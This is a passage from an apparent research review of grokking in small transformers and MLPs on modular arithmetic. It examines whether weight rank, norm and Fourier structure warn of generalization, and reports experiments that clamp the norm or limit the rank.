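Large margins do not explain these low figures, because the output counts for the same four matrices also lie between 8 and 13. In all four matrices, keeping the strongest directions preserved more than 99% of the accuracy, while keeping random subspaces of the same size preserved at most 12.5%.

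About four frequencies (4.2 on average) hold 90% of the embedding's Fourier power. At two directions per frequency, this predicts about eight directions, close to the 7.7 to 8.8 that W_E, W_U and W_out need. W_in and the attention heads' output matrix each need 13. Attention passes on products of waves as well as the waves themselves, which may account for the extra directions.

The last column shows that singular values alone can be misleading. In W_E, 30 directions are needed to reach 99% of the sum of squared singular values, although eight are enough for the network. The other directions are weak leftovers, as in Rangamani's embedding. W_out has far fewer of these, so the same formula would give the two matrices very different ranks even though the network needs almost the same number of directions from each.

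Some matrices have low rank for reasons unrelated to generalization. In each attention head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much the head attends to each position. The combined rank of the four heads' query matrices fell to 4 in every run, including those that never grokked, so it does not show whether a network has learned to add. The rank is this low because the answer depends only on attention from the last position, which always holds the equals sign, so each head needs only one query vector.

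### Why the MLP stays wide

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference between the two networks mainly to their architecture. The transformer uses the same embedding for both numbers, so each frequency occupies two directions, and everything after the embedding receives an input already confined to a few directions. The MLP receives the two numbers in separate blocks of its input, so each frequency occupies four directions, a cosine and a sine for each number.

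The MLP also uses many more frequencies. At the end of training, about 34 of the 48 account for 90% of the power in its first layer. At four directions each, these alone would require 136 directions, more than the layer's 128. Fourier multiplication therefore predicts a low rank only for networks that use few frequencies.

The number of frequencies doesn't predict the MLP's accuracy count. For multiplication modulo 97, twice the number of frequencies that hold 99% of the power is 90.0, close to the final accuracy count of 89.8. But for addition modulo 113, the two figures are 105.5 and 85.5, so the match for multiplication was probably a coincidence.

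The loss function partly explains the MLP's high output count. With squared error, the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, so it has equal power in all 97 of its Fourier components. Each frequency accounts for two of these components, so dropping a single frequency from a network that matches the target changes its outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. The output count allows a change of only 10%, so it cannot fall far in a network that fits its targets well.

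Cross-entropy does not require the outputs to match a fixed list. MLPs trained with it ended with output counts of 70 to 81, depending on the learning rate, which is well below 127 but more than five times the transformer's highest count. The counts fell only late in training, after the MLPs had generalized.

Neither the difference in loss nor the MLP's much weaker weight decay accounts for the gap. When Mehendale and Chopra gave the cross-entropy MLP the same shrinkage per step as the transformer, its final output count rose from 70 to 118. The networks also differed in other ways, such as learning rate and length of training.

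### MLPs with an embedding

If the shared embedding keeps the transformer narrow, MLPs with a shared embedding might narrow too. Truong trained such MLPs on arithmetic modulo 59, with an embedding of width 128. In one set of runs that held the total weight norm fixed at various values, the embedding's squared effective rank ended between about 4 and 12 in the networks that generalized fully. A network held at the lowest norm reached only about 99% test accuracy, and its embedding's squared effective rank stayed at about 42.

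These results suggest that an MLP's embedding can become low-rank without attention. They don't directly test Mehendale and Chopra's explanation, because a low squared effective rank doesn't guarantee a low output count.

Truong also trained networks with ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm. The median final rank was 18 for both addition and multiplication. This illustrates an advantage of rank over Fourier sparsity, because a network that multiplies with waves over exponents can have a flat Fourier spectrum in the usual order of the numbers, but each wave still takes up only two directions.

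The final rank can vary between networks trained on the same task, however. In Truong's fixed-norm runs, a larger norm led to a lower final rank. With ordinary weight decay, stronger decay led to a higher final rank. In a transformer with a fixed norm, the embedding's final rank showed no clear relation to the norm. In some networks with weak decay, the embedding rank was stable at about 22 after generalization, then fell to about 4 much later, while the total norm roughly doubled. A reported final rank is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings and the step at which it was measured.

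AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found a conflicting result in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*. They also trained MLPs with an embedding on modular arithmetic, but with weight decay of only 0.001 or 0.005. They tracked the rank of the embedding E, the first-layer matrix W and their product EW, without stating how they defined rank. W lost rank early, while the training loss was falling, and again around the time of grokking. EW also lost rank, but the rank of E remained largely stable.

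This is partly expected, because the hidden layer receives the embedding only through W, so W can discard directions that E still contains. Very weak weight decay would remove those unused directions slowly. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* makes a similar distinction: the map that determines a network's outputs can have a low stable rank while individual embedding vectors still have components outside the map's main directions.

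It is unclear whether this explains the conflict. Truong concluded that the fixed-norm results do not. Weak decay should leave the embedding with a large norm, and in the fixed-norm runs compression was strongest when the norm was large, the opposite of what AlquBoj and colleagues observed. Settling the question would require training both versions with the same modulus, architecture and form of weight decay. In the networks of AlquBoj and colleagues, at least, the rank of the product EW fell under every setting, and someone who tracked only the embedding would have missed it.

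## Timing and false alarms: do the measures warn of the jump in test performance?

Low rank, a small norm and sparse frequencies are not useful as warnings if they appear only after the network has generalized. These changes are hard to date because a study can use the first detectable movement, the steepest point or the end of the change, and can compare that date with the first rise in test accuracy or with the point where accuracy reaches 90% or 95%. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from these choices.

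### One run, phase by phase

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their standard transformer into three phases using the restricted loss (only the key frequencies kept), the excluded loss (only those frequencies removed), the sum of squared weights, and the Gini coefficients of W_E and W_L.

- Memorization, epochs 0 to 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss both fall. The test loss and the restricted loss stay high, and the Gini coefficients hardly move. The network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies that it will later rely on.
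- Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400. The excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, so the key frequencies are taking over the work on the training pairs. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly. The training and test losses stay flat.
- Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000. The test loss suddenly drops. The restricted loss keeps falling, the excluded loss levels off, and the sum of squared weights falls more steeply. Only now do the Gini coefficients rise sharply.

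The norm started to fall about 8,000 epochs before the test loss did, while the sharp rise in Fourier sparsity coincided with the drop in test loss.

Part of the norm's early decline is uninformative, because it would also occur in a network that only memorized. By epoch 1,400, weight decay alone has shrunk the random starting weights to 25% of their original size, and by epoch 5,000 to less than 1%. The decline after epoch 5,000 needs another cause, and Nanda and colleagues take it as a sign that weight decay drives the formation of the circuit. But the decline is so gradual that someone watching the norm at epoch 5,000 could not tell whether the test loss would drop in 1,000 epochs or in 10,000. The steeper fall is easier to spot, but it comes too late to be a warning.

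In other settings, the change in the weight norm does not precede the jump in test performance. Truong cites a study by Golwala in which the norm consistently lagged the transition, and in the squared-error MLP of Mehendale and Chopra, the norm grew while the network learned to generalize.

### Early and late Fourier rises

Fourier structure can appear much sooner than it did in that run. In the ReLU MLP of He and colleagues, most neurons had a leading frequency by the end of memorization. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the Fourier IPR of W_E in 14 transformers that grokked. In all of them, the IPR rose above its early level before test accuracy reached 95%, usually thousands of steps earlier.

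The architecture cannot explain the difference between those 14 transformers and the one that Nanda and colleagues studied, because they share a design and differ mainly in the modulus, 97 instead of 113. The choice of formula explains more. Suppose that five of 56 frequencies gradually gain power at the expense of the others, with equal power within each group:

| Power in the five strong frequencies | IPR | Gini of norms |
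|---|---|---|
| 9% (all frequencies equal) | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The IPR is halfway through its range when the five frequencies hold about 73% of the power. The Gini coefficient of the norms is halfway only at about 94%, and about a quarter of its range comes from the last 1% of power. The Gini coefficient therefore responds most strongly during cleanup, when weight decay removes the small amount of power left in other frequencies. The same weights could show an early rise in IPR and a late rise in the Gini coefficient.

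The rule for deciding that a measure has risen matters too. Nanda and colleagues describe a sharp rise on a plot. Mehendale and Chopra used an automatic alarm, which can go off at a small change. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of the IPR over a baseline window at the start of training, then recorded the first later step at which the IPR was more than three standard deviations above that mean.

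| Weights | Baseline window (steps) | Early alarms in runs that grokked | Median lead over 95% accuracy (steps) | Alarms in runs that never generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, W_E | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7,625 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer, W_E | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 5,250 | 7 of 7 |
| Transformer, W_E | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 1,000 | 7 of 7 |
| MLP, first layer | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 10,000 | 5 of 5 |
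| MLP, first layer | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 7,500 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, first layer | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 2,500 | 5 of 5 |

(Only nine of the transformers reached 95% after step 10,000, so only those could give an early alarm with the longest window.)

In the MLP, the alarm went off at the first logged step after the window in almost every run, whatever the window's length. The lead is therefore the onset step minus the window length, and it does not indicate when a circuit began to form. With the longest window, the alarm still came 2,500 steps before test accuracy reached the 95% threshold, but accuracy had already reached 37% when the alarm went off.

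### When the rank falls

In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the effective rank of W_in, the matrix that feeds the MLP's neurons, fell twice. The first fall came from passive decay. Random weights use every direction, so as the starting weights faded, the effective rank dropped to about 60% of its initial value and levelled off. This happens whether or not the network generalizes, so they looked for a second fall after step 4,000, when only 2% of the starting weights remained. They dated its start to the point where the rank's rate of decline first reached 20% of its eventual peak.

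In the 29 transformers that grokked, this second fall in rank began on average 1,888 steps before test accuracy reached 95%. But in 28 of those runs, accuracy had already passed 10%, typically 1,750 steps before the fall began. Accuracy averaged 34% when the fall began, compared with about 1% for chance. The fall began before accuracy reached 50% in 25 runs. Whether the rank leads or lags test accuracy therefore depends on the accuracy threshold, even within a single set of runs.

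On average, the fall was steepest 905 steps after the onset, and the steepest point came after the onset in 27 runs. Overall, 63% of the fall happened after the onset. Mehendale and Chopra chose this way of dating the fall using their first 15 seeds. They then trained 15 new ones, in which the average lag was 850 steps. Their smoothing method placed the drop 500 steps too early on an artificial curve with a sudden step, so it does not explain the lag.

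The steepest fall came about the same number of steps after the onset whether the onset was at step 6,500 or step 21,000, and the correlation between the two steps was 0.99. All the runs had memorized their training data within 250 steps, so the second fall is clearly tied to generalization rather than memorization. It is a reliable marker of generalization, but test accuracy shows generalization sooner.

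Measures that use data moved earlier in these runs. The restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 1,970 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before. The output counts (the numbers of directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10%) were halfway through their fall 740 to 960 steps before the onset for W_in, W_out and W_U, and at about the onset for W_E. These timings use a window that starts 3,000 steps before the onset, when test accuracy already averages 16%, so they do not show when each measure first moved.

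The effective rank of the squared-error MLP's first layer does not warn of the jump in test performance. It rose slightly until the onset, from 114.6 to about 116, and on average took another 6,367 steps to fall 1% below its maximum. This fall came after the onset in all 45 runs on three tasks.

### Why published lags differ

In a 2024 study reprinted in his thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, David Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and a 12-layer MLP on images of handwritten digits. In both networks, validation loss dropped suddenly at the same time as the weight matrices became low rank. The plot for the transformer shows a single seed because different seeds generalized at different times.

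This finding is compatible with Mehendale and Chopra's. A fall that begins 1,900 steps before the onset and is steepest 900 steps after the onset would look simultaneous with it on a plot of a long run. The studies also use different reference points, a drop in validation loss and 95% accuracy, which need not coincide.

Truong (July 2026) disputes the claim that the embedding's rank settles at the same time as test accuracy jumps. In MLPs trained on arithmetic modulo 59, with the total weight norm held fixed, the rank settled a median of 17,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90% for multiplication, and 18,000 steps after for addition. The networks had taken about that long to generalize. In a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, the median lag was about 27,000 steps.

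These lags are so long partly because Truong measures them to near the end of the fall, when the rank has completed 90% of its drop from its value at the onset to its final level. The MLPs' lag is about 0.65 times the time to onset with a threshold of 80%, and 1.46 times with a threshold of 95%. A rank that starts to fall with the validation loss, falls fastest soon afterwards and takes another 20,000 steps to settle would fit all three accounts.

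Truong also measured how much of the total fall was complete by the onset. Let r_0 be the rank at initialization, r_g the rank at the onset and r_f the final rank. The completed share is

(r_0 − r_g) / (r_0 − r_f)

This counts everything since initialization, including passive decay, whereas Mehendale and Chopra's main figure leaves passive decay out. They also give figures that include it, which makes a direct comparison possible:

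| Network and matrix | Source | Starting point | Share of the fall complete by onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, W_in | Mehendale and Chopra | After passive decay | 37% |
| Transformer, W_in | Mehendale and Chopra | Initialization | 69% |
| Transformer, W_E | Mehendale and Chopra | Initialization | 78% |
| Transformer without LayerNorm, W_E | Truong | Initialization | 87% |
| MLP with an embedding, W_E | Truong | Initialization | 66% |
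| Transformer with LayerNorm, W_E | Truong | Initialization | 25% |

Passive decay accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. Including it almost doubles the completed share for W_in. With passive decay included, the two studies' figures for the embedding of a transformer without LayerNorm are 78% and 87%, which are close given the different moduli, accuracy thresholds and versions of effective rank.

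Weight decay probably explains part of the disagreement about MLPs too. Truong's MLPs in this comparison were trained with a weight decay of 0.5 to 4, so their random starting weights should have faded during training. Mehendale and Chopra's were trained with a weight decay of 0.01 and kept most of their starting weights until the onset, so there was no early fall to count. The two studies also measured different matrices.

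The strength of weight decay cannot explain the low figure for the transformer with LayerNorm, because Truong trained both transformers with the same range of values. Truong concludes that LayerNorm delays compression. The delay is not caused by LayerNorm making the network insensitive to the size of the vectors it processes, which could have let the network answer correctly while its embedding still had high rank. In a test fixed in advance, Truong added only a rescaling step to the embedding of a transformer without LayerNorm, and 90% of the fall was complete by the onset, compared with 88% for the plain transformer.

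Early generalization could also lower the share. A network that generalizes at step 1,000 has completed less of its passive decay than one that generalizes at step 4,000, even if their learned weights develop in the same way. Counting from the end of passive decay in both transformers would separate this effect from the effect of LayerNorm. Truong's comparison also used few seeds and stopped at 60,000 steps, so the direction of its result is more certain than the exact percentages.

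Late compression also occurs outside arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix W_Q on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, and on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into actions. The gap grew from 0.03 to as much as 1.89 on Dyck languages, and from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62 on SCAN. In both tasks it was still small when the network grokked and kept growing long afterwards, so Xu calls it a consequence of grokking.

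### Networks that never generalize

The alarm that Mehendale and Chopra used, when applied to the Fourier IPR, cannot distinguish networks that will generalize from networks that never do. It went off in all five MLPs trained on random labels and in all seven transformers that memorized the real task without generalizing.

Three of the transformers' alarms may not have been entirely false, because those runs, which used a weight decay of 0.3, ended at 9% to 13% test accuracy. This explanation does not apply to the MLPs with random labels. The alarm goes off when the IPR rises by any amount, so a threshold on the size of the rise might separate the two groups better, although the alarm would also go off later.

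The effective rank shows this trade-off. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of W_in fell by 60% on average in transformers that grokked and by 15% to 23% in the seven that did not. In MLPs, the first layer's effective rank fell by 10.5% in networks that grokked and by 1.1% in those trained on random labels. The size of the fall therefore separates the groups well, but most of the fall happens after the onset.

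Mehendale and Chopra's alarm went off earlier, but with more false alarms, when they applied it to the singular values of the transformer's W_in, using a measure that rises as a few directions come to dominate. With a baseline of 5,000 steps, the median lead was 1,625 steps, but the alarm also went off in all seven transformers that never generalized. With a baseline of 10,000 steps, it went off in three of the seven, and the median lead fell to 750 steps.

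Comparing runs at the same training step removes the effect of time. The next table gives the number of directions that hold 99% of the squared total of W_in's singular values, in the transformers with a weight decay of 1:

| Step | Runs that had not yet grokked | Runs that had grokked | The run that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 73.5 | None | 75 |
| 10,000 | 77.2 | 42.8 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72.2 | 32.1 | 86 |
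| 15,000 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 81 |

At step 5,000, a network that would later grok was almost indistinguishable from the one that never did. By step 15,000, the eight runs that had yet to grok had somewhat fewer directions than that run, but a single control is weak evidence. The large difference in the number of directions was between runs before their own onset and runs after it.

How well rank separates the groups also depends on the matrix. At the end of training, the same count for W_U was about 24 in transformers that grokked and 62 to 73 in those that did not. For W_E, it was about 30 in those that grokked and 34 to 44 in those that did not. Rank is often tracked on the embedding, W_E, but it separated the groups much less clearly there than on W_U.

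A network can also generalize without compressing its embedding, in which case a rank alarm would miss the jump. In Truong's addition MLP with the lowest fixed norm, for example, the embedding's squared effective rank stayed near 42. The rank in the MLP with the next lowest norm fell to about 12, but at the onset the two ranks were 46 and 48, too close to predict which network would compress. In the other MLPs for addition and multiplication, the rank at the onset was typically three to five times the final rank.

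Several studies use networks without weight decay as controls, which may make false alarms look rarer than they are. The gap that Xu measured stayed between 0.03 and 0.14 in such controls on Dyck languages, and below 0.04 on SCAN. But unlike the networks that grokked, these controls did not generalize, and they also did not lose their starting weights to decay. Controls with weight decay would be a harder test of Xu's measure, since W_Q lost rank in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers whether or not they grokked.

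The same issue affects *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026), which measures the gap between the second and third singular values of a matrix built from the weight updates. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and only one of 24 controls showed a comparable decline. However, 18 of those controls had no weight decay. The false alarm came from the other six, which had weight decay but were trained on operations where the network did not generalize, so one in six is the more informative rate. The factors also compare values from early in training with values from after grokking, so they show that the groups end up different but not that the measure gives advance warning.

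Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on their MLPs. Only one gave an early warning in every run that grokked and no false alarms in the controls. It used the size of the gradient, which requires training data to calculate. They treat the result as exploratory because they tried so many combinations.

### Reading the same network in different bases

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, isolated the effect of the basis on a Fourier measure by reordering the numbers while keeping the network and the formula fixed. The study's score uses activations rather than weights, but the problem of choosing a basis applies equally to the Fourier sparsity of weights.

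Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers with LayerNorm on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs and 20 seeds for each modulus. For each of the 512 neurons in the first layer's MLP, the study averages the activation over all pairs with the same answer, then takes a Fourier transform of these averages to find the neuron's strongest frequency. The synchronization score measures how many neurons share the most common strongest frequency, with 0 for chance and 1 for all neurons. A network counts as synchronized when its score reaches 0.5 and stays at or above that level for 500 steps. For modulus 97, a score of 0.5 means that just over half of the neurons share the same strongest frequency.

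For multiplication, the natural order lists the nonzero answers as successive powers of a single base. Sivasankar compared this order with numerical order and with 20 random orders, using the same activations for all of them.

| Modulus | Power order: synchronized before grokking | Mean lead (steps) | Usual order: synchronized before grokking | Mean lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 19 of 20 | 1,960 | 1 of 18 | −2,311 |
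| 97 | 17 of 19 | 1,237 | 1 of 11 | −1,327 |
| 113 | 13 of 20 | 405 | 0 of 18 | −2,306 |

(The totals leave out runs that never synchronized in the given order. Negative leads are lags.)

The power order reached the threshold before both alternatives in 59 of the 60 networks. Anyone using only the usual order would have concluded that the structure appears after grokking, although in most of these networks it was present before. Weight-only measures also carry this risk, since Furuta and colleagues found that the embeddings of networks trained on multiplication can look completely flat in the usual order.

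Part of the power order's lead came from the fixed threshold of 0.5, because the power order's score tends to be higher even in untrained networks. For modulus 97, the 95th percentile of untrained scores is 0.24 for the power order and 0.05 for the usual order. From those levels, the power order had to rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold, and the usual order by 0.45. Sivasankar repeated the comparison, requiring the same rise from each order's own untrained level. The power order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus and every size of rise tested.

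The study also covers six other finite groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining them. For these, the group's irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. Reading the activations in this basis beat random orders on all six groups under the fixed threshold. When the required rises were equal, the advantage held in every comparison on four groups and in 7 of 10 on a fifth. It disappeared on the sixth, the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, where trained networks put about half of their power into representations that the score leaves out.

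The result also depended on how the score was calculated. For one group with 72 elements, an earlier version of the score treated two mathematical descriptions of the same frequency as different frequencies, so neurons with the same frequency could be counted separately. With that version, only 6 of 20 runs appeared to synchronize before grokking. Merging the two descriptions raised the count to 17, and also requiring the score to stay above the threshold for 500 steps lowered it to 10.

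### A lead is not a prediction

An earlier version of Sivasankar's study claimed that synchronization was a causal precursor of grokking and its earliest available predictor. Sivasankar withdrew both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim changed the weight decay after synchronization but never manipulated synchronization itself, and the significance test compared the results with shuffled labels in a way that produced almost no variation. Truong cites that version's mean lead of about 1,700 steps on modular addition, but Sivasankar no longer relies on the addition results.

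The current version compares synchronization with memorization as a warning sign, a simple check that many studies of early warnings lack. Of its 180 networks, 179 grokked, and all 179 had memorized their training data first. In every task, memorization led grokking by a wider average margin than synchronization did. Judged by lead time alone, reaching 99% training accuracy would be the better warning sign, yet it doesn't indicate whether a network will generalize. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will precede grokking. Comparing different orders of the answers avoids this problem, because memorization happens at the same step whichever order is used.

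Synchronization is also a weak predictor of when a network will grok. Within tasks, networks that synchronized earlier had only a slight tendency to grok earlier, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.18. The strongest correlation in a single task was 0.53, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine tasks, and the correlation for multiplication modulo 97 was −0.08.

A forecaster could predict the onset by waiting for synchronization and adding the average delay. For multiplication modulo 97, the errors of this forecast would have a standard deviation of 1,110 steps, compared with 549 steps for always predicting the average onset without looking at the network. The forecast based on synchronization would be worse in eight of the nine tasks. Sivasankar suggests that the delay depends on how fast weight decay removes the memorized solution, which a score of agreement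 between neurons does not measure.

The same two comparisons, with memorization and with the average onset, would be a fair test for any weight-only measure. The steepest fall in the transformer's rank passes the first comparison, since it follows the onset rather than memorization, but it comes too late to forecast the onset. The table below gives each measure's timing and its behaviour in controls.

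| Measure | Lead or lag | Behaviour in controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, standard transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | Starts to fall about 8,000 epochs before the test loss | Passive decay lowers it in any run with weight decay |
| Gini coefficients of W_E and W_L, standard transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | Rise sharply while the test loss drops | One run, without a matched control |
| Fourier IPR of W_E, transformer (Mehendale and Chopra) | Leads 95% accuracy by 1,000 to 7,625 steps, depending on the baseline | Also rises in 7 of 7 runs that never generalize |
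| Fourier IPR of the first layer, MLP (Mehendale and Chopra) | Early, with a lead set by the baseline | Also rises in 5 of 5 runs with random labels |
| Effective rank of W_in, transformer (Mehendale and Chopra) | Starts to fall 1,900 steps before 95% accuracy, steepest 900 steps after | Falls 15–23%, compared with 60% in runs that grok |
| Effective rank of the first layer, MLP (Mehendale and Chopra) | Starts to fall 6,400 steps after 95% accuracy | Falls 1.1% with random labels, compared with 10.5% |
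| Squared effective rank of W_E, MLP (Truong) | Settles 17,000 to 18,000 steps after 90% accuracy | Stays high in a network that reaches 99% accuracy |
| Singular value gap of W_Q, Dyck and SCAN (Xu) | Small at grokking, grows long afterwards | Stays small without weight decay |
| Synchronization of activations, multiplication (Sivasankar) | Leads 95% accuracy by 405 to 1,960 steps on average | Memorization leads by more, and all 60 networks grokked |

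## Forcing the norm, the rank or the Fourier structure

Timing alone cannot show whether a weight measure influences generalization, because weight decay shrinks the norm and removes weak singular directions and unused frequencies while also helping the network generalize. Varying the weight decay doesn't separate these effects, because strong weight decay lowers the rank as well as the norm, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found.

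A better test forces one quantity and leaves the rest of training alone. If generalization requires the norm to fall first, a network whose norm can't fall should never generalize. If it requires the rank to fall first, a network that starts with low rank should generalize sooner. If it requires Fourier structure, a push towards the right sinusoids should speed it up, and an equally strong push towards unrelated patterns should not. In practice, every manipulation also changes something else, so the conclusions depend heavily on the control runs.

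### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues trained their MLP on addition modulo 59, with 40% of the pairs and weight decay 1. Without intervention, its total norm was about 54.6 when test accuracy first reached 90%. In further runs, they clamped the total norm to a chosen multiple of 54.6 from a fixed step onwards, by multiplying all three weight matrices by a common factor after every update. Each clamped run had the same starting weights, training pairs and early training as an unclamped control.

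The table gives the median step at which 16 networks reached 90% test accuracy, for the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

| Multiple of the usual norm | Norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every norm in the table, so they don't need to reach the norm at which free networks generalize. But the norm strongly affects how long they take. At learning rate 0.001, the time grew 19-fold from the lowest norm to the highest, while changing the learning rate eightfold changed the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

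With the highest norm and a learning rate of 0.001, no network generalized before step 20,000, and a few still had not by step 30,000. Stopping at step 20,000 would have suggested that a high norm prevents generalization, which is how Truong and colleagues had interpreted their earlier, shorter runs.

A finer sweep of ten norms showed that the median time T grows roughly exponentially,

T ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

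where ρ is the multiple of the usual norm. Every additional 10% of norm roughly doubles the time. The formula fits up to ρ = 1.25, but at 1.30 the measured time is only about 0.7 of the predicted one. Four moduli from 41 to 71 gave similar exponents, between 7.1 and 7.9. With modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 of their usual norm memorized the training pairs but did not generalize within the budget, so a norm can also be too small.

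The clamp rescales the weights thousands of times, which might itself disturb training. The runs at 1.00 are one control for this, because they undergo the same rescaling and generalize about as fast as free networks. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, added a stricter one by continuing training from a single saved state in four ways. With modulus 59, the networks took the following number of further steps to generalize:

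| Treatment from step 800 | Further steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clamp at the current norm divided by 1.15 | 1,525 |
| No clamp | 4,225 |
| Clamp at the current norm | 7,200 |
| Clamp at the current norm times 1.15 | 24,162 |

The three clamped groups differ only in the level of the norm, so the rescaling procedure cannot explain the differences between them. The unclamped networks were faster than those clamped at the current norm because their norm continued to fall.

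The norm has to stay at its new level to have this effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, by factors from 0.70 to 1.30, and then let training continue freely, the time stayed within about 15% of the control's. The optimizer soon brought the norm back to its usual course.

### Low norms and high norms

The speed-up at low norms is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary regularization. Truong and colleagues also trained unclamped networks with weight decays from 1 to 8. Stronger decay led to faster generalization at a lower norm, and the low-norm clamped runs fell on the same curve of generalization time against norm. Truong and colleagues therefore don't claim the speed-up as a separate effect of the norm.

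They do claim the high-norm delay, arguing that weight decay only lowers the norm and so cannot produce these slow, high-norm states. But the comparison included no weight decay below 1, which weakens this argument. With a weight decay of 0.3, unclamped networks in the same study generalized at a norm of about 63, the same level as the clamp at 1.15. If those networks also took about 13,000 steps to generalize, weaker decay would account for the delay too.

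The clamp and weight decay should have partly overlapping effects, because both multiply all three matrices by a common factor. When the clamp holds the norm above its usual value, it has to scale the weights back up after weight decay shrinks them, which weakens the effective weight decay. On sparse parities, Truong and colleagues found that weaker weight decay reproduced the effect of a high-norm clamp.

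### Larger norms, larger scores

The clamp also changes the size of the network's scores. In an MLP with three weight matrices, making every weight 15% larger multiplies the scores by about 1.15³, or 1.5. This matters for cross-entropy, the loss based on the probability of the correct answer, because its gradient almost vanishes once that probability is close to 1. Suppose the correct answer modulo 59 scores 10 above each of the 58 wrong ones. The network then assigns a total probability of about 0.26% to the wrong answers. If all the scores grow by half, the margin becomes 15 and this probability falls to about 0.002%. The gradient on the correct score shrinks in proportion, by a factor of about 150.

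Truong separated the two effects by dividing the scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the scores without changing the norm. With modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% delayed generalization from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Dividing the scores by 1.5 at this higher norm brought them back to about their original size, and the networks generalized at step 4,700. Truong estimates that restoring the scores exactly removes 83% of the delay with modulus 59 and 89% with modulus 97.

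The temperature hardly affected how fast the networks memorized, so it didn't simply speed up all learning. Two networks with the same norm can differ more than threefold in how long they take to generalize.

With a squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the scores. Raising the norm by 15% still delayed generalization, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and the cause of this smaller delay is unknown. Even with cross-entropy, the total norm does not fully determine the time to generalize. When Truong kept it constant but moved weight between the embedding and the output matrix, that time changed by a factor of up to 2.2.

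The same study also gives reason to doubt the exponential law at the highest norms. At 1.25 times the usual norm, limited numerical precision rounded the correct answer's probability to exactly 1 for 31% of the training pairs. The networks generalized at about step 25,000, close to the law's prediction of about 26,000, but with more precise 64-bit arithmetic they had not generalized by step 60,000. Rounding may therefore explain the slower growth at 1.30, and it is less certain that networks at such high norms would generalize at all in exact arithmetic. At 1.15, the results from the two precisions agreed.

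LayerNorm weakens the link between norm and scores, and clamping the norm then has much less effect. In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues clamped one group of weights at a time. Holding the unembedding norm above its usual value delayed generalization at most twofold, and clamping weights in earlier layers had a similar effect. Without LayerNorm, the total norm mattered even more than in the MLP. The median time to generalize rose from 718 steps at 0.85 of the usual norm to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15, growing as about the 15th power of the norm.

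### Limiting the rank

Mehendale and Chopra kept the rank of a matrix W at or below r throughout training by replacing W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. They chose the starting values of A and B so that the entries of AB had the same variance as the original weights.

Writing W as a product AB affects training even when r is large enough to allow full rank. It changes how each gradient step moves W, much as an adaptive learning rate with momentum would. It also changes the effect of weight decay, because shrinking A and B penalizes the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. The right control for a rank-limited product is therefore a product AB with no rank limit.

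Limiting the rank slowed the MLP down when compared with the proper control, a full-rank product, but comparing it with an ordinary MLP suggests the opposite. The ordinary MLP reached 95% test accuracy at step 12,483 on average, while the full-rank product reached it at step 1,667, more than seven times sooner. On two other tasks, the full-rank product was 7.2 and 8.4 times faster than the ordinary MLP. A product limited to rank 32 took 4,133 steps, which is three times faster than the ordinary MLP but 2.5 times slower than the full-rank product. At rank 16 or below, the network did not generalize within 100,000 steps.

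The MLP's solution uses most of its directions, so it is no surprise that a limit hurts. The transformer is a better test, because its finished solution needs only about 13 directions in W_in, the matrix that feeds the MLP's neurons, and about eight in the embedding W_E. Mehendale and Chopra trained five transformers at each limit:

| Rank limit | W_in: runs that generalized | W_in: mean onset | W_E: runs that generalized | W_E: mean onset |
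|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-rank product) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
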